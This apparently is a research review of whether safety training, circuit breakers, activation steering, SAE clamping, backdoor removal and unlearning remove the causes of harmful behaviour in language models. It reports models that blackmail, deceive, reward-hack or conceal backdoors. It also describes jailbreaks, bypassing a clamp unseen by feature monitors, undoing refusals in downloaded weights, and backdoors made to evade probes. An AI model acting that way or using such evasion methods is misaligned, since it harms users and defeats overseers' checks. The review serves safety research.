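*Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) studied how a model reaches a correct answer. The test items came in pairs that differed in one element, such as a "not", which reversed the right answer. Deng decoded each layer's activations as if that layer were the last, to see which answer the model would give at that point. The middle layers often gave the wrong answer, and the late layers corrected it. To check that the decoding had not created this pattern, Deng transplanted middle-layer activations into a neutral context, where they made the model produce the wrong answer.

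Training on outputs could make the underlying cause worse. When Deng fine-tuned a small Qwen model on correct answers, its accuracy on new items rose from 96.5% to 100%, but the middle layers' tendency towards wrong answers grew to 2.8 times its earlier size. Adding a penalty for that tendency during training also gave 100% accuracy and cut the tendency by 67%. In a larger Qwen model, the penalty led to higher accuracy after Deng compressed the middle layers (94.3%, compared with 87.2% without it).

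The outcome varied between model families. In Llama-3-8B, the tendency was already small, and training on outputs made it smaller. Deng also trained both families to reverse a preference. Both reached perfect accuracy, but the Qwen model learned a late correction on top of the old preference, while the Llama model changed in its middle layers. The experiments used short items with one-word answers and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they can't establish how common the problem is in safety training. They do show that two models can score the same when one has only corrected the old preference and the other has come closer to replacing it.

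Training on outputs sometimes improves a model's answers without changing the internals that researchers measure. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's first-attempt accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3%. Probes that detect calculation errors from its activations worked about equally well at all 13 stages of training. A few probes can't rule out other internal changes, but the result suggests that a model can give better answers without getting better at recognising its mistakes.

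### Misalignment that waits for a cue

Dubiński and colleagues' study is the most direct test of whether training on outputs leaves a cause of misalignment in place. It examines conditional misalignment, which appears only when a prompt contains certain cues. They took three remedies for emergent misalignment that seem to work on standard questions and tested them on questions changed to resemble the bad training examples.

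One remedy is to mix the bad examples with good ones, as in the fish recipes. The version of GPT-4o trained on that mix gave misaligned answers only to sea-themed questions, and it scored as well as the original on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A developer who relied on that test and on generic questions would have found nothing wrong.

Dilution did even less against insecure code. After training on 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt, which asks for the answer as Python text. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, did so 31.2% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues also tried a mix with 90% insecure code. GPT-4o's rate was still below 0.4% on the standard questions, but it was 25.0% under the coding prompt. So 10% of good examples was enough to pass the standard test, but cutting the bad examples from 90%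 to 20% barely lowered the rate under the coding prompt.

Another remedy is to train on good examples afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Under the coding prompt, 0.41% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. This worked far better than dilution, but a small part of the cause evidently survived.

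Results from larger-scale training are less comforting. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of their training tasks (reward hacking). The models became misaligned more broadly. After later safety training on conversations, they no longer showed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where they acted as agents.

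The rates below come from Dubiński and colleagues. The row on teaching refers to the educational version of the insecure-code data, which Betley and colleagues used as a control.

| Training | Model | Misaligned on standard questions | Misaligned with a matching cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisoned fish recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | up to 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
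| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | GPT-4o | about 0.1% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

As the last row shows, broad misalignment is nearly absent from that control in GPT-4.1 only when the question doesn't mention preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect of this kind, with 0.3% misaligned answers.

Dubiński and colleagues hypothesise that a model can fit bad examples by changing its behaviour everywhere or only in contexts that resemble those examples. Training on good examples from other contexts would then counteract the general change but hardly affect the contextual one. When a prompt contains a cue from the bad examples, the model misbehaves as broadly as in ordinary emergent misalignment, well beyond writing bad code. The contextual change does seem to exist before any remedy is applied. When Betley and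 colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, prompts that evoked coding raised its rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad examples and changes the instructions that accompany them. For instance, a developer who has to train on data containing insecure code adds a line such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and leaves it out afterwards. Because the line already accounts for the insecure code, the model can fit the data without much change to how it behaves when the line is absent.

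Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that a prompt protects better the more strongly it brings out the bad behaviour before training. This fits the explanation, since a model that already shows the behaviour when prompted has little left to learn from the examples. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, reported that inoculated models had still learned the unwanted behaviour. Their models seemed fine with no system prompt, but the system prompt "You are evil" brought the misalignment back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree.

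Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless system prompts, as well as prompts that ask for evil, could trigger harmful behaviour in inoculated models. One harmless prompt told GPT-4.1 to be "maximally truth-seeking". The same harmless prompts had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

Inoculation can also strengthen the triggered behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. When a question about the model's name included the same instruction, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs when the model was tested without a system prompt. When the inoculation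 prompt was restored, the rate was close to 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought out the persona at substantial rates. A second inoculation prompt worked much better, with the persona returning only under very similar prompts.

Dilution hid a tendency that the bad examples had already linked to a context. Inoculation creates a new link, and the developer can't easily predict how far it extends. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a version that uses an invented marker word earlier in training. System prompts containing the word raised misalignment, often even when they negated the word. But the size of the problem depends on the model and the data. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), which partly replicates the conditional misalignment study with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, only 3 of 721 answers under harmless cues were misaligned. Dubiński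 and colleagues had also found a low rate for that model and dataset.

Some of these experiments probably make inoculation look worse than it is in practice. The training answers usually came from another model, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers (on-policy training). Dubiński and colleagues tested the difference by training models on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the exact inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% of the time after training on another model's. Harmless variants of the prompt no longer triggered misaligned answers after on-policy training. The method also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

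Including written reasoning in the training answers also helped. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the exact inoculation prompt fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. Most of that drop may have come from something other than the reasoning, because training on the same answers with the reasoning deleted also lowered the rate, to 6.3%. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that adding training examples in which the model reports on itself also reduces the spread of misalignment to related prompts.

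Dubiński and colleagues do not advise developers to abandon any of the three remedies, which often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts and lower it on prompts with a cue. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's own reinforcement learning, where training was probably on-policy and included reasoning. Their tests did not include the inoculation prompt, though, so the figure is weak evidence about how much misalignment a cue could still trigger.

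### Training on the reasons for good conduct

Kutasov and colleagues' work on Claude offers the best case that training on text can address the causes of harmful behaviour, because examples that included ethical reasoning worked much better than examples of the right action alone. Conversations about users' ethical dilemmas worked best, but only when Claude had revised the answers to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. Without that revision, the misalignment rate was 19%, compared with about 1% for the full procedure.

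Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. According to Anthropic's shorter account, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the material was unrelated to the blackmail scenario. In another variation, they placed an instruction to be ruthless before examples of good conduct, and misaligned behaviour fell further. This is almost the reverse of inoculation, since the model learned to behave well despite the instruction rather than badly because of it.

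Training a model on reasons may affect the causes of its behaviour more than training it on actions alone, because many different internal processes can produce the same correct action. A model could refuse to blackmail an executive because it objects to coercion, or because the emails resemble its training examples. Fewer processes could produce an explanation that also makes sense in a copyright dispute. But Kutasov and colleagues measured behaviour, and they acknowledge that they lack a full explanation of why their methods work. They also found that, even after training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This was still true of Claude Opus 4.5.

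Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, give a reason for caution about training a model on documents that describe how it should behave. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes, and trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 190 million tokens about a charter that the AI should follow. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 assignments that fitted both the charter and seeking profit. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning assignments (2%) clearly favoured profit, that figure dropped to 13%. In conversation, the model still knew the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

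Some shift was to be expected, because only those 164 assignments distinguished the two motives. Still, it is striking that the shift was so large and that the model's stated principles did not reflect it. Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the documents described but the fine-tuning never demonstrated. GLM-4.5-Air followed these rules 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. The researchers note that AI companies may use better methods than theirs. Anthropic tested whether its improvements lasted through further harmlessness training, but not through training on data that favour the opposite conduct.

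### Must training on outputs be superficial?

Emergent misalignment comes from training on outputs, and that training also changes internal features such as the toxic persona. If training on text can create such a broad tendency, it could in principle remove one too, and training on 10,000 good examples came close to doing so in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment.

Training on outputs can also have broad effects that are good. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), researchers trained models only to judge whether their own answers were safe. The models then wrote safer answers and resisted unfamiliar attacks better, although they did less well on familiar kinds of harmful requests. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes training a model on immediate reactions to situations,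 each expressing a belief about something such as one's own worth or competence. This also shifted the model's responses to questions about other levels of the same belief. The researchers inferred those beliefs from the replies to which the model assigned the highest probability, so they found a broad pattern of responses but did not identify an internal cause.

Training on outputs tends to change a model only superficially when that is enough to produce the approved text. Two opening words were enough for refusals, and a late correction was enough for Deng's Qwen model. Developers can make such shortcuts less useful by varying the contexts, starting some examples in the middle of a harmful answer, or requiring reasons as well as actions. They can't confirm from the same outputs that the shortcut is gone, because a model that still uses it may answer every question they ask exactly as a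 model without it would.

Refusal training leaves one cause of misuse, the model's knowledge, in place almost by design. It rewards the model for declining to explain explosives to a would-be bomber, while the rest of training rewards the model for knowing chemistry. Someone who downloads the weights only has to undo the refusal. Developers have no legitimate reason to keep a tendency to blackmail or deceive, but to remove it completely they have to find the contexts in which it survives, and Dubiński and colleagues warn that an exhaustive search may not be practical.

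## What changes when harmful processing is interrupted inside a model?

After training a model on its outputs, a developer still has to guess which prompts will bring the harmful behaviour back. Circuit breakers are an attempt to avoid this guesswork. People can ask for bomb instructions in countless ways, but Zou and colleagues point out that the harmful answers form a much better-defined set, so their training targets the activations that occur when a model writes such answers.

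### How circuit-breaker training works

The training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful answers. The retain set contains text that the model should go on handling as before, such as ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. If a model already refuses harmful requests, a request for a bomb recipe produces the activations of a refusal, but the training is meant to act on the processing that produces harmful answers. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the request in many examples and kept only the harmful answer. For Llama-3-8B, they also put refusals in the retain set to preserve the model's existing ability to refuse.

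They keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy by means of a small add-on to its weights. Both copies read the same harmful text $x_s$. If $r(x_s)$ stands for the frozen copy's activations and $r'(x_s)$ for those of the copy in training, the rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\text{ReLU}\left(\frac{r(x_s)\cdot r'(x_s)}{\|r(x_s)\|\,\|r'(x_s)\|}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two activations. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the training creates no pressure to widen the angle beyond 90 degrees.

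For a harmless text $x_r$ from the retain set, the training penalises any distance between the two copies:

$$\mathcal{L}_r=\|r(x_r)-r'(x_r)\|_2.$$

The balance between the two losses shifts during training. At step $t$ out of $T$, with a constant $\alpha$, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r.$$

Training starts with weight $\alpha$ on the rerouting loss, which disrupts the harmful representations, and no weight on the retain loss, which penalises disturbing everything else. The weights shift gradually to $0.75\alpha$ and $0.25\alpha$ halfway through, and to $0.5\alpha$ each by the end.

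Unlike DPO's formula, this one contains activations and no answer probabilities, so it doesn't specify what the model should write in place of the bomb recipe. In practice the model tends to produce a refusal or incoherent text. Zou and colleagues also tried pushing the harmful activations towards one fixed random direction, as the unlearning method RMU does, but training failed to converge in their setting.

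To see what the training had changed, the researchers gave the original and trained copies of Llama-3-8B the opening words of a harmful answer and compared their activations layer by layer. At layer 5, the activations hardly differed. From layer 10, the first of the two layers that the loss targets, the trained copy's activations pointed in a sharply different direction from the original's, even before the model had generated any text. They were also often much larger, although the loss doesn't require this.

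### The 2024 results

Zou and colleagues tested the models on plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. The table shows how often the models complied on average and under two of the attacks, prefilling and GCG. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. GCG adds a string of characters to the prompt and optimises the string until the model complies. MT-Bench rates the quality of ordinary conversation out of ten.

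| Model | Average compliance | Prefilling | GCG | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 95.0% | 88.7% | 7.60 |
| Mistral-7B, adversarially trained | 31.7% | 46.9% | 7.8% | 6.00 |
| Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | 9.8% | 4.9% | 11.2% | 7.53 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.1% | 84.9% | 44.5% | 8.05 |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 3.8% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 8.00 |

The prefilling column is the most impressive, because prefilling defeats refusal training that affects only the first few words, while a circuit breaker can act in the middle of an answer. The GCG column supports the claim that the method doesn't depend on the attack. The Mistral model adversarially trained against GCG resisted that attack slightly better than the model with circuit breakers, but it did much worse on average.

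Circuit breakers modestly increased how often Llama-3-8B refused ordinary requests, from 2.2% to 6.2% on a sample of real user conversations. Later tests by other researchers weakened the paper's claims of robustness.

Two smaller experiments in the same paper are more informative about causes than the headline results. In one, Zou and colleagues divided the harmful texts into six categories, such as cybercrime, and trained a separate model on each. Each model resisted requests in its own category well, but its resistance to requests in other categories depended largely on how similar those categories were to its own. Training on narrow categories also carried over less than training on broad ones. The choice of category should have made little difference if one representation were responsible for harmful outputs in general. Apparently there are many harmful representations, and the training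 disrupts those that the examples activate.

The other experiment replaced the circuit breaker with a probe. Zou and colleagues trained the probe on the same two sets of text and used it to monitor the ordinary model's activations. Whenever the probe flagged a token as harmful, the software stopped the answer and substituted a refusal. Across five test conditions, the better type of probe reduced average compliance in Llama-3-8B from 32.6% to 6.8%, while circuit breakers reduced it to 3.1%. In Mistral-7B, the probe reduced it from 80.6% to 14.3%, and circuit breakers reduced it to 11.2%.

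The probe had an easier test, because the attackers did not know about it and so did not try to fool it. But it came close to the circuit breaker's result while leaving every cause of the harmful answers in place. We therefore can't conclude from low compliance rates that a circuit breaker has removed a cause.

### Does redirecting a representation remove its cause?

The rerouting loss trains the model to change an activation's direction, which need not remove any information. For example, rotating the two-number activation (3, 4) by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3). The cosine between the two is zero, so the loss is at its minimum, but reversing the rotation recovers the original activation exactly. The later layers would still produce nonsense from (−4, 3), because pre-training fitted them to activations like (3, 4).

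Real circuit-breaker training probably doesn't produce such a tidy rotation, and it may well destroy some of the information. But the loss is equally low whether training destroys the information or moves it to where later layers can't use it.

Other evidence suggests that much of the original mechanism survives. In the Llama-3 example, activations in the early layers hardly changed. The training also used an add-on that applies a correction to the original weights without deleting them. And because the model breaks down on bomb recipes but still answers questions about baking soda, some part of it must still detect dangerous chemistry.

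A model that had never learned the chemistry would behave differently from a rerouted one. It might respond to a request for a bomb recipe with confident but useless instructions. Its activations would probably resemble those of an informed model in most respects, since both would process the same grammar and everyday words. The rerouting loss instead aims to break down the model's processing by pushing its activations to be orthogonal to what they were before rerouting.

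The breakdown is still useful against a user who can only write prompts, because circuit breakers resisted far more attacks than refusal training did in the 2024 tests. But the experiment on categories suggests that developers can't assume they have covered every harmful representation.

### What steering and clamping leave alone

Steering acts on the same activations without any training of the model. To remove a direction $v$ from the residual stream, rather than add a multiple of it, the operator computes

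$$\tilde h=h-(h\cdot v)\,v,$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $h\cdot v$ measures how much of it the activation $h$ contains.

Clamping uses the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). With the unexplained remainder written as $e$, an activation is $h=\sum_i z_i d_i+e$. Suppose that the operator selects a set of features $S$ and holds each at a value $c_i$. In the standard form of clamping, which Cui and colleagues use, the result is

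$$h_{\text{clamp}}=\sum_{i\in S}c_i d_i+\sum_{i\notin S}z_i d_i+e \;=\; h+\sum_{i\in S}(c_i-z_i)\,d_i.$$

If a harmful feature has strength 6 on some token and the operator clamps it to 0, the clamp subtracts six units of that feature's direction. If the feature is already at 0, the clamp does nothing. Clamping is therefore a kind of steering whose strength depends on how active the feature is on each token. The middle expression shows that clamping doesn't change the features outside $S$ or the remainder $e$.

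Steering disappears when the operator switches it off, so it is tempting to regard any change to the weights as more fundamental. But some weight changes are just steering in another form. If a layer computes $Wx$ from an input $x$, then adding $v s^\top$ to its weights gives

$$(W+v s^\top)x=Wx+(s\cdot x)\,v.$$

In late 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved a small Qwen model's mathematics by rewriting some of its weights without any training. The small model tended to get stuck repeating itself, and Astra built a direction that isolated the repetition. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (2026), from the University of California San Diego, then showed that the edit was equivalent to pushing the model's activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depended on the activations. A permanent edit to the weights can therefore do exactly what a temporary edit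 to the activations does. Whether an edit removes a cause depends on what it changes, not on whether it is permanent.

Successfully steering a model with a direction also doesn't reveal what that direction means inside the model. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one direction that steered a model for four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he added it. For example, one strength made the answers negative in tone, while other strengths produced unrelated effects. He also found two directions that each steered for one task but, when added together, steered for a third task unrelated to either. Neither result should be possible on the usual view, in which a direction represents a concept and a larger amount of the direction means more of the concept.

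Hewitt constructed these directions to behave oddly, so they don't show that the refusal direction or the toxic persona feature is equally odd. He accepts that some directions may be as simple as they look, though he rejects the suggestion that directions found by averaging are more natural than his. But his result means that finding a direction that switches a behaviour on and off isn't enough to show that the model itself uses it to produce the behaviour.

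Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that single units in a model's MLPs, selected without any extra training, steer behaviour about as well as directions trained to steer it. If many different units and directions can control a behaviour, finding one that does is weak evidence of having found the behaviour's underlying cause.

### Bringing back a behaviour with the clamp in place

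Cui and colleagues devised a direct test of whether a clamp blocks every route to a behaviour, which would make the clamped features a complete bottleneck, or only the most visible route. They leave the clamp on and look for a small change elsewhere in the activation that brings the behaviour back:

$$h_{\text{rec}}=h_{\text{clamp}}+\delta.$$

The change $\delta$ must avoid the directions that the SAE uses to read the clamped features. Otherwise the search could succeed by undoing the clamp.

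Their experiment on knowledge used multiple-choice questions from a test of hazardous biology and a clamp on features that respond to biology. A model can answer such questions correctly by luck or because it favours the first option, so Cui and colleagues presented each question with its four options in all 24 possible orders and kept only those that the unclamped model always answered correctly. They then collected the 91 cases in which the clamp made the model choose a wrong answer.

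With the clamp still active, a restricted search found a $\delta$ that restored the right answer in 90 of the 91 cases, and the clamped features showed no measured drift from their fixed values. An unrestricted search restored all 91, but the clamped features moved substantially. Someone monitoring only those features would have seen nothing unusual in the restricted case, although the model was again answering almost every question correctly.

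In a check on six of the cases, the smallest changes $\delta$ restored no answers, somewhat larger ones restored four, and doubling that size restored all six. Enlarging $\delta$ further did not move the clamped features, so the recovery did not depend on overriding the clamp.

Similar recoveries occurred in simpler tasks. In one, GPT-2 Small must identify which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. Clamping the features that favour the right name made the model prefer the wrong one on 37 prompts, and a small change elsewhere corrected all 37. In another test, clamping removed information that a probe could previously read from the activations. The restricted search recovered about 75% of the lost readings, compared with 82% for the unrestricted search.

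Cui and colleagues also reversed most of the refusals that a clamp had produced in a safety experiment, and they traced the recovery mainly to the remainder $e$ that the SAE doesn't explain. This tracing covered only the refusals, so it is unknown whether the biology answers returned by the same path. The finding is consistent with the formula for clamping, which leaves the remainder unchanged. Researchers often treat the remainder as reconstruction error. If it contains enough information to drive a behaviour, clamping every harmful feature in the dictionary would not fully block that behaviour.

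The 90 out of 91 may overstate how much knowledge the clamp failed to remove. The search for $\delta$ aimed directly at the correct option, so it may have created some right answers instead of restoring them. A chatbot's users also could not run the test, because it requires access to the activations and a separate search for each question. Cui and colleagues present it as a diagnostic. They limit their claim to the SAEs and sets of features they tested, and they allow that a clamp designed to resist recovery might do better.

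Even within those limits, the experiment shows that a developer can't cite quiet features as proof of a removed cause.

### Steering compared with training on outputs

Even if steering doesn't reach a root cause, it might protect better than training on outputs. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared DPO, which trains on outputs, with three steering methods. They gave each method the same number of safety examples and tested it on three models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. CAA adds the average difference between safe and unsafe activations. The second steering method pushes along a direction taken from a probe, and the third and most elaborate is flow-based steering.

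Guan and colleagues tested each model with two jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. AIM is a role-play prompt, and refusal suppression tells the model to avoid the phrases it would use to refuse. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions and tested them again. The first four columns of numbers show the share of attacks that succeeded, and the last two show the share of safe requests that the models refused.

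| Method | AIM | AIM after fine-tuning | Refusal suppression | Refusal suppression after fine-tuning | Over-refusal | Over-refusal after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 41.1% | 73.5% | 28.8% | 39.4% | 20.5% | 16.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% | 43.6% | 1.7% | 14.9% | 27.7% | 17.5% |
| CAA | 40.7% | 73.9% | 29.1% | 39.8% | 21.7% | 16.4% |
| Probe-based steering | 40.9% | 73.5% | 28.9% | 39.1% | 20.3% | 16.4% |
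| Flow-based steering | 30.8% | 60.2% | 19.8% | 35.8% | 28.1% | 30.8% |

Two of the three steering methods made almost no difference. The third, flow-based steering, helped somewhat, but it also made the models refuse more safe requests and lowered their scores on a general knowledge test from 65.9% to 61.6%. Training on outputs clearly outperformed all three. These results suggest that working inside the model doesn't necessarily mean working closer to the cause.

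DPO's advantage shrank after the harmless fine-tuning, when AIM succeeded 43.6% of the time. This is worse than in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, where models kept much of their safety. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, tasks and training methods differed, but together they show that developers can't assume safety training will last. Both attacks still succeeded least often against DPO, so the steered models were no more resistant in absolute terms.

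Flow-based steering matched or beat DPO in some tests with only a few carefully filtered examples. DPO improved steadily with more data, while the other two steering methods gained little from it. These comparisons used attacks that did not adapt to the defence, and some experiments used only one training run. Guan and colleagues did not include circuit breakers, so their results don't show how circuit breakers compare with DPO.

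Reading the activations was more useful than changing them. After the harmless fine-tuning, the two jailbreaks succeeded on average 50.0% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter model with DPO. When Guan and colleagues used a probe to flag harmful answers and replaced those answers with refusals, the figure fell to 4.2%, while refusals of safe requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. Separate models that read the text detected harmful answers slightly better than probes did, but a probe needs far less extra computation because it uses activations the model already produces when writing the answer. Like the probe in the circuit breaker paper, this one acts as a filter, so its success doesn't show whether the causes of harmful behaviour have been addressed.

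### Steering towards honesty

The best case for steering comes from work on honesty, where the problem is more often misalignment than misuse. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* describes experiments with Llama-3.3-70B, which is much larger than the models Guan and colleagues used. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios and had the model respond to each one twice, once under an honest system prompt and once under a malicious one. They then found the direction that best separated the two sets of activations, and a boundary between the honest and dishonest sides.

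The boundary made selective steering possible. Ordinary steering shifts the activations of every token, while the two selective methods shift only those that fall on the dishonest side. One method moves them to a fixed target on the honest side. The other, mirror steering, moves them in proportion to their distance from the boundary, so activations just past it barely change.

Steering with the same direction reduced dishonesty from several sources. On a test that instructs the model to lie about facts it knows, honesty rose from 53.6% to 81.2%. In a version of the game Among Us, where some players must deceive the rest to win, steering only the deceivers raised the honest side's share of wins from 49% to 95%. Steering also helped an AI agent investigate models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a behaviour. The agent discovered the behaviour about 85% of the time, up from roughly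 40%.

Other evidence suggests that the effect occurs in more than one model. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* reports that spreading steering across many layers made six of seven models more honest than steering at a single layer or not steering at all.

The most revealing test of whether steering addresses causes used a version of Llama-3.3-70B with emergent misalignment caused by fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Steering raised its honesty from 46.2% to 79.4%, above the 56.3% measured before that fine-tuning. But broad misalignment fell only from 40.7% of answers to 24.2%, or to 20.8% with mirror steering. The original model had shown none. At least half of the misaligned answers remained after the model's honesty had been more than restored, so dishonesty can't have been the cause of those.

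The honesty direction came from the model before its bad fine-tuning. It still worked afterwards, which suggests that the fine-tuning had left the direction largely intact. If so, the steering counteracted the effects of the fine-tuning without reversing the changes it had made. That would also explain why one direction could help against lies that came from a prompt, a game or the weights, much as a drug that lowers fever helps with many infections without treating the infections themselves.

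This kind of steering is valuable to a developer who doesn't know where a model's dishonesty comes from, but it made the model's everyday answers worse. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* compares the steered model's answers to everyday requests with the unsteered model's, where a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The fixed-target method, which produced the 81.2% honesty score, won only about 9% of these comparisons. Mirror steering won about 42%, with an honesty score of 75.5%. The activations for many ordinary tasks lay close to the boundary between honest and dishonest activations, or on the dishonest side, so the fixed-target method kept correcting the model when it was not lying.

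The best layer and strength also differ between models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) found that a strength chosen in single-turn chat can be substantially wrong when the same model works as an agent. The honesty researchers gave their method about a 40% chance of being able to run permanently without recalibration for each use, and they were about 50% confident that their direction would work for forms of misalignment they had not tested.

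### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering one behaviour often changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) notes that several studies found such effects, particularly on safety. According to the honesty researchers, earlier work showed that even steering for a harmless purpose can make a model easier to jailbreak. They also report that, in tests with a benchmark called SteeringSafety, steering for one trait frequently changed others unintentionally.

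*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* cites evidence that choosing a steering direction perpendicular to the directions for everything that should stay the same doesn't eliminate the interference, and that the similarity between two directions is a poor guide to the outcome. Hewitt's experiments may help explain why. The angle between two directions describes the activation at one layer, but dozens of later layers process it further, and the effect of adding two directions together need not equal the sum of their separate effects.

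A steered feature can be a cause of harmful behaviour even if steering it has side effects. Removing the oxygen from a house would prevent fires and also harm the residents, but oxygen is still a cause of fire. Side effects do make experiments harder to interpret, because a drop in dangerous answers may come from one of them. Researchers can partly check for this by steering the model equally hard in random directions. If that reduces dangerous answers just as much, the chosen direction had nothing special to do with the behaviour.

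### Trying to switch off backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in the prompt. Researchers install backdoors in models to create a harmful tendency whose origin they know. In *Ghost Hunt* (posted November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use steering to switch off the backdoors in 16 such models.

Their motivation was practical. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosts more than 9,000 with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the refusal direction. Removing it changes a model's weights, so users can't easily tell whether the creator also added a backdoor.

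Harabor and colleagues built a steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to make probes for detecting backdoored models. It worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor in every model in a family without breaking the models. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and a different direction might do better. Still, the result is a clear reason not to assume that a probe that detects a behaviour also identifies its cause.

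Some people design backdoors to be even harder for a probe to detect. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes models trained so that their activations on triggered prompts match those of a clean model.

Reports of success in removing backdoors also need to be checked against what the researchers measured. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* re-examines attempts to remove backdoors with steering and related methods. The standard measure checks only whether the model still produces one exact output. If the backdoor makes the model refuse with "I am sorry" and it now refuses with "We are sorry", the backdoor counts as removed. The measure also doesn't cover whether the model remains useful on normal prompts. Harabor and colleagues found a related problem with multiple-choice tests, which can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

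Harabor and colleagues had more success with a direction built from the trigger itself. That makes sense, because the trigger helps cause the behaviour, so a direction built from it is more likely to capture the activations that set the behaviour off. But someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger, so they can't build this direction.

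## Can dangerous knowledge be deleted, or only hidden?

A developer needs some idea of a backdoor's trigger to switch it off, but dangerous knowledge is easier to specify. For example, a developer can collect texts on the chemistry of explosives and try to remove whatever the model learned from them, without guessing how a user will phrase a request. If this works, it removes one cause of misuse. The user still has the harmful aim, and the model may still try to help, but it will lack the knowledge to do so.

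Removing knowledge from a model can limit the harm it does, even though any harmful tendency remains. A model that tends to deceive its evaluators would probably succeed less often without information about how they build their tests. If it had to work that out in written reasoning, someone might notice.

### What unlearning should achieve

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes exact from approximate unlearning. Suppose that a training procedure $A$ turns the data $D$ into a model $A(D)$, and that $D_f$ is the part of the data to forget. Exact unlearning, written $U$, has to give the same result as training again without that part:

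$$U(A(D),D_f)\;\overset{d}{=}\;A(D\setminus D_f).$$

The $d$ means the two sides have the same probability distribution. Training involves chance, such as random starting weights, so two runs on the same data produce different models.

One exact method, SISA training, divides the data into parts and saves intermediate versions of the model, so that the developer has to retrain only what the forgotten data affected. According to the survey, this costs too much for large language models. Approximate unlearning therefore allows a limited difference. In the usual formulation, for every set $S$ of possible models,

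$$\Pr[U(A(D),D_f)\in S]\le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[A(D\setminus D_f)\in S]+\delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

These definitions compare whole models, including their weights. The methods developers use on language models usually lack such a guarantee, so researchers have to test the finished model, often just by asking it questions.

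### RMU and the junk in the activations

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, aims at the activations. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Training uses hazardous texts $x_f$ and harmless texts $x_r$, and the loss has a part for each:

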